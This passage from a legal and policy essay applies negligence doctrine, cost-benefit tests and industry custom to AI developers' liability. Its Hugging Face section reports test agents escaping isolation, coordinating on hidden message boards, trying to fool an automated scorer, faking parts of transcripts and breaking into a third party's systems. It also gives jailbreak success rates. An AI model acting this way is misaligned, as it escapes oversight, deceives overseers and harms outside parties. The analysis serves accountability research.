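Mance also doubted that employers could have used the statistics to decide how low to set the noise limit. Among 60-year-olds exposed for 40 years, the tables implied that noise would raise the share with a given degree of hearing loss by about 6 percentage points at 86 decibels, 5 at 85 and 4 at 84. If employers had been required to act on every measurable risk, the limit would have fallen towards 80 by the same reasoning.

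The better-informed employers were Pretty Polly and Courtaulds, whose subsidiary Meridian was one of the four defendants. Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work* attributes their earlier understanding to greater resources and research, and to the debate over the European proposals. The trial judge found that by the start of 1983 both companies understood the risk well enough that they had to act. He gave them two years to measure the noise, supply protectors and train staff, which made them potentially liable from 1985. Neither had to pay in these cases, because the workers who sued them had not proved any damage.

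The Court of Appeal had allowed only six to nine months, reasoning that employers should already have known which workshops were too loud. The majority restored the two years, but Mance would have given Courtaulds no more than nine months because it had already surveyed its factories. On his approach, an employer that has already done the preparatory work gets less time to act.

### What the minority saw

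Lords Kerr and Clarke would have held employers liable in negligence from the late 1970s. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, they thought the code and other material available by 1976 should have alerted employers to the danger to vulnerable workers. Employers could have reduced that danger with ear protection "at not inordinate cost".

This is a powerful argument, because knowledge of the risk hardly changed between 1976 and 1988, while the official view of how much hearing loss was acceptable did. If the date of knowledge simply means the date when people knew of the risk, the minority had the better case. The majority were in effect dating a change in the standard that society expected. In an earlier case, Lady Justice Hale had distinguished between holding that an employer should have known of a risk and holding that it should have taken certain steps to meet it.

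The two sides also disagreed about a law that required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The minority would have judged with hindsight whether the factory was safe. What the employer could have foreseen would have mattered only in deciding what was practicable. The majority held that safety itself depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. An executive deciding under uncertainty would much prefer the majority's approach.

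The result was close. Five of the nine judges who heard the case at its three stages would have found for Baker, as O'Leary, one of her barristers, correctly points out in *Factory fit*. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, concluded that the decision effectively eliminated claims from people exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels from 1978 to the end of 1989. That goes slightly too far, since better-informed employers could still be liable from 1985, but most of these workers were left without a remedy.

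### The penalty for knowing more

Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had investigated the danger more seriously than their competitors and became liable five years sooner. The trial judge admitted that this was "not attractive" but thought it inevitable under a test that depends on what each employer understood. O'Leary more bluntly suggested that employers might do well to remain ignorant of the danger.

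Lord Mance shared the concern and would have given all the employers the same date. He accepted that an employer should have to do more if its research produces new facts. But the two companies had drawn on the same published material as everyone else and merely formed a stricter view of what to do about it. He thought it wrong to blame them for going further than other employers but not far enough. Lord Dyson disagreed, so Mance's view had no majority and the earlier date stood.

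The law penalises companies for failing to act on what they know, not for knowledge alone, which partly answers the criticism. Courtaulds could have avoided liability by handing out ear protectors in time, but the protectors cost money, which a competitor that had investigated less did not have to spend. For an AI developer, acting on a worrying result might mean delaying its most valuable product while rivals that ran fewer tests go ahead.

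The law also holds employers to what they *ought* to know. An employer that did not investigate when a reasonable one would have is treated as though it had, so it gains nothing from its ignorance. Tony Gibson of the Port of Auckland lost on this basis. He did not know what happened on the night shift, but he should have known that the port was bad at finding out. Employers can still benefit from ignorance where they have no duty to inquire, as average employers did in *Baker* because the official code relieved them of the need to ask.

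AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, especially before release. The knitting companies in *Baker* were in a different position, because both sides accepted that an employer's own research would have revealed no more about the risk than the published material did. A test result that only the company has seen is the kind of new fact that Mance thought should increase an employer's duties, so even his more lenient approach would offer an AI executive little protection.

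The developer's control of the evidence also makes wilful ignorance harder to prove. An outsider could show what a knitting company should have known by pointing to a published table. If an AI company never runs a test, there may be no way to establish what the test would have found. A duty to inquire would therefore work better for AI if it specified the inquiries, such as testing each major model for certain capabilities or searching past records for signs of escape. A regulator could then act against a company for failing to make an inquiry, without guessing what it would have found.

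Anthropic searched its old cyber tests and, as a result, disclosed break-ins by its own models. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and could have truthfully told its board that it knew of no such incidents. If the law counted only actual knowledge, that developer would face less legal risk than Anthropic. If the law imposed a duty to search, a record that was clean only because the developer never looked would count against it. Such a duty could not cover dangers that nobody yet knows how to look for, so even the most diligent company would still face some uncertainty.

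### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest recent test of what counts as notice of a danger in AI. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards for the tests and relied on isolation from the internet to contain the models. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how agents running on the models got past those controls, found login details left exposed online, and used them to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

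Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and announced the incident two days later. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

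For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

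The investigators also found that agents had successfully faked small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. This can affect what an executive knows, because the people who report to the executive may rely on those records.

The METR findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but poor evidence of what OpenAI's managers should have expected. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's handling of the affair. OpenAI has given the fullest account of the warnings before the attack.

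### Warnings inside the company

In May, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving each other messages through an internal software store. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

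On 5 July another alarm led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it had identified, and reported the flaw to the supplier. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents began using a new message board, and on 9 July one agent got through the network controls by a different route.

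These were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm outside the company but apparently had not yet. They are better evidence of notice than a general prediction that AI might become dangerous, because they involved the same company, the same kind of test, and agents already breaking rules to finish their tasks. *Stokes* would treat them as knowledge the company actually had.

OpenAI maintains that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communications. But the staff who investigated the June alarm had identified the board. The legal issue for a named executive would be whether a competent person in that role would have made sure such a report reached someone with the authority to stop the tests. An executive cannot read every alert but could reasonably require staff to escalate any case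 in which a model under test reaches the internet without permission.

By 5 July the case for notice was much stronger, because staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI can fairly reply that it responded quickly and that the agents then used a separate, previously unknown flaw. That reply succeeds if the danger was a particular hole in the software, because OpenAI had closed it. But if the danger was that capable agents would keep looking for holes, closing one did little, and a competent executive would probably have kept the evaluations suspended until somebody understood why the agents had broken out. The second description fits the events since May better, though that is easier to see now than it would have been that weekend.

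Only six days passed between the discovery on 5 July and the start of the break-in. The two years allowed in *Baker* are no guide to such a case, because knitting companies had to survey factories and persuade thousands of people to wear ear protectors. Leaving a test switched off takes no time, while rebuilding a secure test environment might take months, so an executive may have to stop testing immediately but have much longer to fix the environment.

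OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is not an admission that a competent person would have responded earlier. A fair judge would want to know how many similar alarms staff received that spring and how many came to nothing.

### California's case and OpenAI's answer

The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in networks and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they often behaved deceptively or destructively to complete a task. It also says the company chose to remove safeguards during testing and used a flawed test environment, and alleges that it "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The Attorney General also points out that OpenAI had been warning about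 AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

These allegations are not equally strong as evidence of notice. The public warnings show that OpenAI took the general danger seriously, but nobody would have known from them which test to stop. The European proposal of 1982 was similarly general, and the majority in *Baker* did not accept that it was enough to change what was expected of average employers. Test results showing what a particular model could do are more specific, and the escapes in May and June are more specific still.

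The words "ignored or missed" also cover two different failings. A law against knowing misconduct would reach only an executive who ignored a sign, whereas a reasonable-steps duty could also reach one who missed it. A non-profit that sued OpenAI earlier made the more ambitious argument, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI's account supports the narrower claim that some staff knew agents had broken out of their limits, but not that anyone knew of the attack while it was happening.

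OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who says the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Most of this happened after the attack, so it is more relevant to the court orders California wants than to what OpenAI should have foreseen.

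A problem shared with other labs makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it also suggests that the danger was recognisable. California's argument is stronger if the other labs identified the danger in the spring, and OpenAI's is stronger if they learned of it from the Hugging Face incident.

The court may never have to decide these questions for an individual executive, because the state has not named one as a defendant. Xinhua reports that California is seeking orders to stop the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the surrender of any resulting profits.

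### When another company's accident becomes a warning

For executives at other developers, the important date is probably 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced what had happened. After that, anyone running similar tests without the usual safeguards had a public example of agents escaping and attacking a third party. Mustill said there was "no excuse for ignorance" after *Noise and the Worker* was published, and the same seems true here. The detailed reports in August gave other companies specific things to check, including whether isolated agents could communicate and whether staff were setting them impossible tasks.

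More than one company had warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. In November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other incidents, that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model made a false report to Philadelphia police. These are allegations, and incidents this varied do not show that each company should have expected every kind. But an executive at any of the five would now find it hard to argue that only other companies needed to worry about agents acting outside their instructions.

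Other companies can learn only from incidents they hear about. California alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. If so, executives at other companies had no public notice of more than 50. Some may have been trivial or repetitive, but a rival's safety team could not judge that without seeing them.

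Disclosure can also hurt a company, because its reports become evidence in the next lawsuit. METR's investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, although they stand by their conclusions. A duty to investigate and report serious incidents would reduce this problem, since a company could no longer protect itself by keeping investigators out.

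## How much precaution is enough when nobody can state the probability?

Even if an executive knew or should have known of a danger, a court still has to decide how much a competent person would have spent on reducing it. Two legal tests compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Both require an estimate of the probability of that harm, and for the worst dangers of AI, nobody has an estimate that other informed people would accept.

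### A sunken barge and a mine roof

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

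Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

He put no numbers into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse, and he left open whether custom should decide if someone had to be aboard at night. Lawyers now usually apply the formula one precaution at a time. As *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* explains, they compare the cost of each precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss.

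The formula is part of American negligence law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. That liability applies mainly to the company. Juries may never see the formula; under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

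The British test is stricter. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of underground roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not "reasonably practicable". In that case, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

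Gross disproportion still guides the enforcement of UK health and safety law, and workplace-safety laws in Australia and New Zealand also use the phrase. No court has applied it to the release of an AI model. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but it publishes rules of thumb. Its nuclear specialists started from the position that a precaution's costs could be up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

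The tests also differ in who loses when the probability is unknown. In an American negligence claim, the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant should have done more. In *Edwards*, the mine owner had to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so an owner who could say nothing about the risk would probably lose. A named executive is better placed under the UK duty of responsibility, because the regulator has the burden of proof. Ramakrishnan would help American claimants by letting a jury infer negligence when a model has clearly malfunctioned. In a stronger version of his proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

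Britain may drop the word "gross" from its gross disproportion test. In *Baker v Quantum*, the factory-noise case, Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking what is "proportionate" instead (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). Nail's law firm had proposed a test that was the same in substance. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle (Minhinick, 2026, *Building our nuclear nation*), but by the end of September 2026 it had made significant progress on only ten (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

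American regulators are moving in a similar direction. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, describes a plan to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". One critic complained that the rule forced companies into ever stricter measures and that "reasonable" was ambiguous. "Proportionate" is no clearer, and the trade union Prospect, in *Time to stop talking and start acting*, wants the government to define it.

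### A delay that costs $200 million

Suppose an AI company could delay a new model to improve its safeguards. The delay would cost $200 million and might prevent a cyberattack that would do $50 billion of damage. Whether that cost is grossly disproportionate depends on how much the delay would reduce the chance of the attack. The table treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than ten times the benefit, which is the highest of HSE's rules of thumb.

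| Reduction in the chance of harm | Value of the reduction | Hand formula | Gross disproportion (factor of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $250 million | Delay required | Delay required |
| 0.4 points | $200 million | Break-even | Delay required |
| 0.1 points | $50 million | Not required | Delay required |
| 0.04 points | $20 million | Not required | Break-even |
| 0.005 points | $2.5 million | Not required | Not required |

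HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* counts the cost of a precaution net of whatever the company itself gains from it. If the delay saved the company $50 million in later repairs, its net cost would be $150 million and the Hand break-even would fall to 0.3 points.

Two informed people could easily disagree by enough to change the answer, even if neither holds an extreme view, because modest differences at each step multiply.

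| Step | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the dangerous capability | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that someone then uses it to cause the harm | 10% | 5% |
| Share of that risk that the delay removes | 50% | 10% |
| Resulting reduction in the chance of harm | 0.5 points | 0.005 points |

The two people's final figures differ by a factor of 100, although their estimates never differ by more than a factor of ten at any step. The first gap could come from the testing alone, since evaluators usually do not know how often their tests miss a capability. Agreeing on a verbal rating would not resolve the difference either. Anthropic and its outside reviewers agreed that the risk from its models was "low", but both 0.5 and 0.005 per cent would ordinarily count as low.

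One might object that delay should not count as a precaution. According to Ramakrishnan, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts applying negligence law ask whether a company was careful in what it did, not whether it should have done it. If a model causes harm through behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent, Weil thinks a court could not point to any reasonable precaution, so he prefers strict liability.

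Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a British case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if a club could not play there without substantial risk, it should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to second-guess such choices, but he doubts they would do so for a dangerous AI system. He found no case in which a developer had defended a model's misaligned behaviour as unpredictable, though this proves little because there have been few cases about such behaviour. Still, his account of the law seems right, so an executive cannot assume that having no technical fix excuses the release.

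### Acting on the highest estimate

When the probability is uncertain, HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. This often shows whether a precaution is required without anyone having to agree on a figure. If every credible estimate of the reduction were above 0.4 points, for example, both tests would require the delay. But here, some estimates are above each break-even point and others are below it.

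If the executive acts on the highest estimate, whichever credible person is most worried controls the decision. The argument for this rule is that underestimating a catastrophe is worse than wasting $200 million. But a single pessimistic adviser could then change what the law requires, even if the other nine thought the risk negligible. If that adviser's estimate is the same when the delay ends, the executive must delay again.

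An executive can avoid this by weighting the estimates. Suppose the higher estimate has a 10 per cent chance of being right and the lower one 90 per cent. The average reduction is then about 0.055 points, worth $27 million. That is too little to require the delay under the Hand formula but enough under gross disproportion with a factor of ten. The Hand formula requires the delay only if the executive gives the higher estimate a weight of at least 80 per cent, while gross disproportion with a factor of ten requires it at a weight of 7 per cent or more.

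The weights are still a matter of judgement, but a board can more usefully discuss whether the worried adviser has at least a 7 per cent chance of being right than whether the model is "safe". The calculation also shows that an executive who is fairly confident that the risk is tiny could reasonably release the model under one legal test but not the other.

### Precaution has risks too

The precautionary principle is meant for situations like this. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 environmental agreement, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures. This is a good answer to an executive who wants proof of danger before doing anything. But it does not establish whether a $200 million delay is cost-effective, and deciding that requires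 the original calculation.

A stronger precautionary rule would forbid a company to release a model until it had shown that the model was safe. No current test can show that, so the rule would amount to a ban on advanced models. Some people want such a ban, but a legislature would have to enact it, because a court could not easily find it in a duty to take reasonable steps.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong precautionary principle defeats itself, because precautions create risks of their own. Ramakrishnan gives examples from AI. A company worried about liability might train its model to refuse harmless questions about doses of medicine, or hold back a system that helps doctors diagnose patients. Manufacturers have probably withdrawn useful vaccines because of the risk of lawsuits. A model that can find weaknesses in software may help defenders more than attackers,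 although he considers that an open question.

The calculation should include the risks that a precaution creates. Suppose that delaying the model cuts the chance of the $50 billion attack by 0.5 percentage points, but also leaves hospitals and banks without a tool for finding their own weaknesses, which raises the chance of an equally costly attack by 0.1 points. The net reduction is 0.4 points, exactly the break-even point under the Hand formula. If the tool helped defenders slightly more, the formula would no longer require the delay.

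An executive who wants to release the model has a reason to exaggerate this benefit. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that developers may claim to predict the benefits of AI accurately while insisting that its harms can't be predicted. Estimates of benefit and harm should therefore meet the same standard of evidence. If a company counts the attacks its model might prevent, it should be able to say which defenders would use the model and how soon they could fix the flaws it finds.

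### Choices that the company can reverse

A company can also favor decisions it can undo. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights. It can also release a model in stages. Ramakrishnan describes giving operators of critical infrastructure early access, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to powerful models in this way.

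Staged release may also be much cheaper than delay. Suppose it costs $10 million and removes half as much risk as the full delay. It is then worth $125 million on the higher estimate and $1.25 million on the lower one. If a cost must exceed ten times the benefit to be grossly disproportionate, staged release is required on both estimates, because on the lower one its cost is eight times the benefit. The two people in the example can therefore agree that it is required without agreeing about the danger.

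Taking the cheap precaution first also weakens the case for the expensive one, which an executive who compared only "release now" with "delay" would miss. Moving from staged release to full delay would cost another $190 million and remove the other half of the risk, an expected loss of $125 million on the higher estimate. Even on that estimate, the Hand formula would no longer require the delay, though the gross disproportion test still would.

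Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has done. If someone has already used it to design a pathogen, cutting off access will not eliminate the pathogen. Staged release works best when early problems are visible and limited, and it offers little protection against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs. A model can also cause damage before any release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Delay has irreversible effects too, for instance on a patient whom an earlier release would have helped.

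Liability can also encourage the less reversible choice. Ramakrishnan points out that if a criminal uses a model with published weights, the victims will find it harder to prove which model it was than if the company had kept a record of its use. A selfish company therefore has a reason to publish the weights. Negligence law discourages this, because choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason is evidence of carelessness.

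### Paying to find out

If the disagreement is about facts, the company may be able to resolve it before deciding. Suppose an executive thinks the two estimates are equally likely. The average value of the delay is about $126 million, less than its $200 million cost, so under the Hand formula the company should release. Suppose also that a study could show which estimate was right. The company would still release if it were the lower one, but if it were the higher one, the company would delay and be $50 million better off in expectation, because the delay would be worth $250 million. That result has a 50% chance, so the study is worth up to $25 million.

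That figure assumes a perfect study, and real evaluations are much less informative. A test that missed the capability half the time would be worth less, and a test has no value if its result would never change the decision. A long study is also itself a delay. The most useful study may be of the safeguards instead of the model, because the two people in the example disagree by a factor of five about how much of the risk the delay removes, and engineers could test the improved safeguards directly.

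*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own internal risk assessments could also supply the probability and loss figures that the Hand formula requires. These assessments could be useful evidence of what a company had reason to know, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the system, since a misaligned model might misjudge or conceal the very risk being assessed.

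For common harms, observed injury rates can replace an estimated probability. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes treating an AI system as negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing. This test would work well for self-driving cars, which have accident rates per mile, but it can't be applied to a $50 billion attack that has never happened.

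Knowing more can also increase the company's legal exposure, as it did for the better-informed employers in *Baker*. Ramakrishnan adds that if a court finds an American company knew of a risk, the company may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. He thinks changing liability rules cannot fully solve this problem, and wants regulation that requires developers to investigate. Without such regulation, investigating is often best for the public but risky for the executive who orders it.

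### When the possible loss is enormous

The example used a large but limited loss. If the possible harm were $50 trillion, the Hand break-even would fall from 0.4 percentage points to 0.0004, or four chances in a million, and with a factor of ten it would fall to four in ten million. If the harm were human extinction, almost any probability above zero might seem to justify almost any precaution.

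No evaluation can distinguish a risk of four in a million from one of four in a billion, so for risks this small the formula's result depends on numbers that nobody can check. The formula could also seem to forbid delay, because someone could claim that delay carries a tiny chance of an equally terrible outcome, perhaps by letting a less careful company get ahead.

A court could reasonably refuse to consider a possible catastrophe until there was some evidence of how it would happen, such as a test showing that the model could perform the hardest steps. Courts already ignore some remote possibilities. The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* won because the chance of a ball injuring a passer-by was so small. But the possible loss there was one injury, and it is much harder to defend dismissing a one-in-a-million chance of killing millions of people. Requiring evidence would stop courts from basing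 decisions on invented disasters, but they would also ignore a real one that nobody yet knew how to test for.

A company's own calculations also leave out part of an extreme loss, because the company can lose only what it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic $10 million safety programme would cut the chance of that harm from 2 to 1 per cent, a $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5 per cent, and a $200 million programme would cut it to 0.1 per cent. If those are total costs, moving from the second programme to the third costs an extra $150 million and avoids an expected $800 million of harm, so the Hand formula clearly requires it. But it saves the company's shareholders only about $20 million in expected losses, because they cannot lose more than the $5 billion.

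Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* supports strict liability on the grounds that serious risks can remain however careful everybody is. Ramakrishnan argues against it because the company would pay whether or not it took the last precaution, whereas under negligence, taking that precaution might spare it from liability altogether. He admits that this incentive would still be too weak for the largest harms. An executive would be wrong to count only what the company might have to pay, and a document that did so would look terrible in court.

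### Judging how the executive decided

A regulator could avoid choosing a probability by asking how the executive reached the decision. The FCA's list of considerations already tends toward this approach, and HSE does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument for leaving out a precaution. A regulator could check whether the executive had worked out the break-even probability, heard from people whose estimates fell above and below it, and considered cheaper options than a full delay. The PRA decided Carlos Abarca's case at TSB on failures of this sort, without having to say how likely the bank's new platform was to fail.

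Process is also easy to imitate, and TSB had plenty of paperwork before its failed IT migration. Two executives could follow the same careful process and make opposite decisions about the $200 million delay, and both would pass under this approach. Accepting both may be right for estimates between 0.04 and 0.4 points, since the two legal tests give different results in that range.

The regulator could still hold executives to their own figures. An executive who wrote down a reduction of 0.5 points and released the model anyway would need a very good explanation, because even the more lenient test required the delay. But executives would learn to write down low numbers, or none. A regulator could then treat a missing estimate as a failure in itself, and ask what evidence supported a low one.

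A legislature could go further and name the steps. Ramakrishnan suggests it might hold officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe their company wrongfully caused if they had not employed competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. No such law exists for AI developers. Under such a law, a court would not have to decide how probable the disaster had seemed, but an executive who had hired the investigators would still have to decide whether to release the model.

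## Is it enough to do what other AI companies do?

An executive accused of doing too little can often reply that the rest of the industry did no more. Common practice, which lawyers call custom, is good evidence of what people in a trade consider worth doing. Courts rarely accept it as a complete answer, because a whole trade can be careless. Mr Justice Swanwick took this position in *Stokes*, and Justice Gault did so later in the Port of Auckland case. No court has yet decided how much weight to give AI developers' common practice.

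### Two tugs without working radios

The best-known American case on custom is about two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, that were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter, around midnight on 8 March 1928. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

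The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. The master of another tow heard the gist of the morning forecast, saw his barometer falling and took shelter behind the breakwater. Three more tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse, but the masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed it because their radios did not work. The radios belonged to the masters and were "partly a toy", and the tug company neither supplied nor checked them.

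Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula in *Carroll Towing*, decided the appeal for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He held that tugs without working radios were unfit for the voyage. The company had to share the losses with the owner of the barges, which had also been unfit. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a master could use it to learn of dangers he could not discover any other way. The *Montrose*'s master admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like the evening one.

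Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said that courts must decide in the end what the law requires, and that some precautions are so vital that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them too.

Lawyers often quote that passage, but Hand did not need it to decide the case. He found that there was "no custom at all", because one line equipped its tugs with radios and the others relied on their crews to bring them. When some companies had thought radios necessary, he said, the court could at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper* reports trial testimony that radio use was almost universal. Both accounts could be true if most tugs carried a set but few owners paid for it. On either account, the court faulted the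 company for lacking a precaution that others already used.

Some courts have found professionals negligent even when they followed their profession's standard practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington did so for eye doctors who had not given a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma. Other judges have been more cautious. In a 1996 case about boat building, a federal appeals court said that courts need good reason to find that a whole trade has lagged. Another court, in a passage collected by the legal database vLex, said that judges override custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent.

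### Why judges respect custom

Custom gives people fair warning, because a tug company can find out what other tug companies do but not what a judge will later decide it should have done. Fair warning matters more when the law punishes a named executive, who might lose a career for breaking a standard that nobody had stated.

Custom also reflects experience. If a practice has survived years of storms and insurance claims, people with money at stake have had many chances to improve it. A judge usually sees one accident, in which the missing precaution looks obviously worthwhile, and doesn't see the thousands of voyages on which it would have cost money and done nothing. Respecting custom therefore keeps judges from setting technical standards they are poorly equipped to design.

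Custom can also protect a defendant from hindsight, because people settle on a practice before they know which voyage will end badly. Hand relied on the conduct of the four masters who took shelter, remarking that courts seldom have such evidence of impartial experts' opinions, since the masters had acted on theirs at the time. What other executives did with similar information before a disaster is better evidence than an expert witness's opinion of what they should have done.

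These arguments are strongest when the people who set the practice also suffer when it fails. Tug companies and barge owners made contracts with each other, so a barge owner who wanted a tug with a radio could offer to pay more. A hospital attacked by a criminal using an AI model usually has no contract with the developer. Developers' practice may therefore reflect what they and their customers want, and only slightly the interests of people outside those contracts.

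### What developers do now

The broadest comparison of current practice is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers, and seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for four of the six areas.

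| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
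| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The grades measure companies against the experts' view of good conduct, not against what a competent executive would do. A defence lawyer would argue that the panel was describing best practice, as Gibson's lawyers said of the main prosecution expert. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The Index came out just before the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not take the attack into account. It is more useful for showing which practices are common than whether a C is good enough.

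Nearly every developer publishes something about its models. Information sharing is the only one of the six areas in which no company received an F, although five of the nine scored D or D-. Developers also commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how well safeguards in 54 models prevent them from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

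Such safeguards are common but imperfect. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, people tried to break 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts on the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent on the least resistant. Even at 0.3 per cent, someone who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is much less common. Only the top three companies scored above D+ for risk assessment. The experts ranked OpenAI first for its broad evaluations and its work with outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, a model's ability to improve AI, and the company's internal use of the models. Whistleblowing practice has varied too. In the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that only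 OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so after press reports about restrictive terms.

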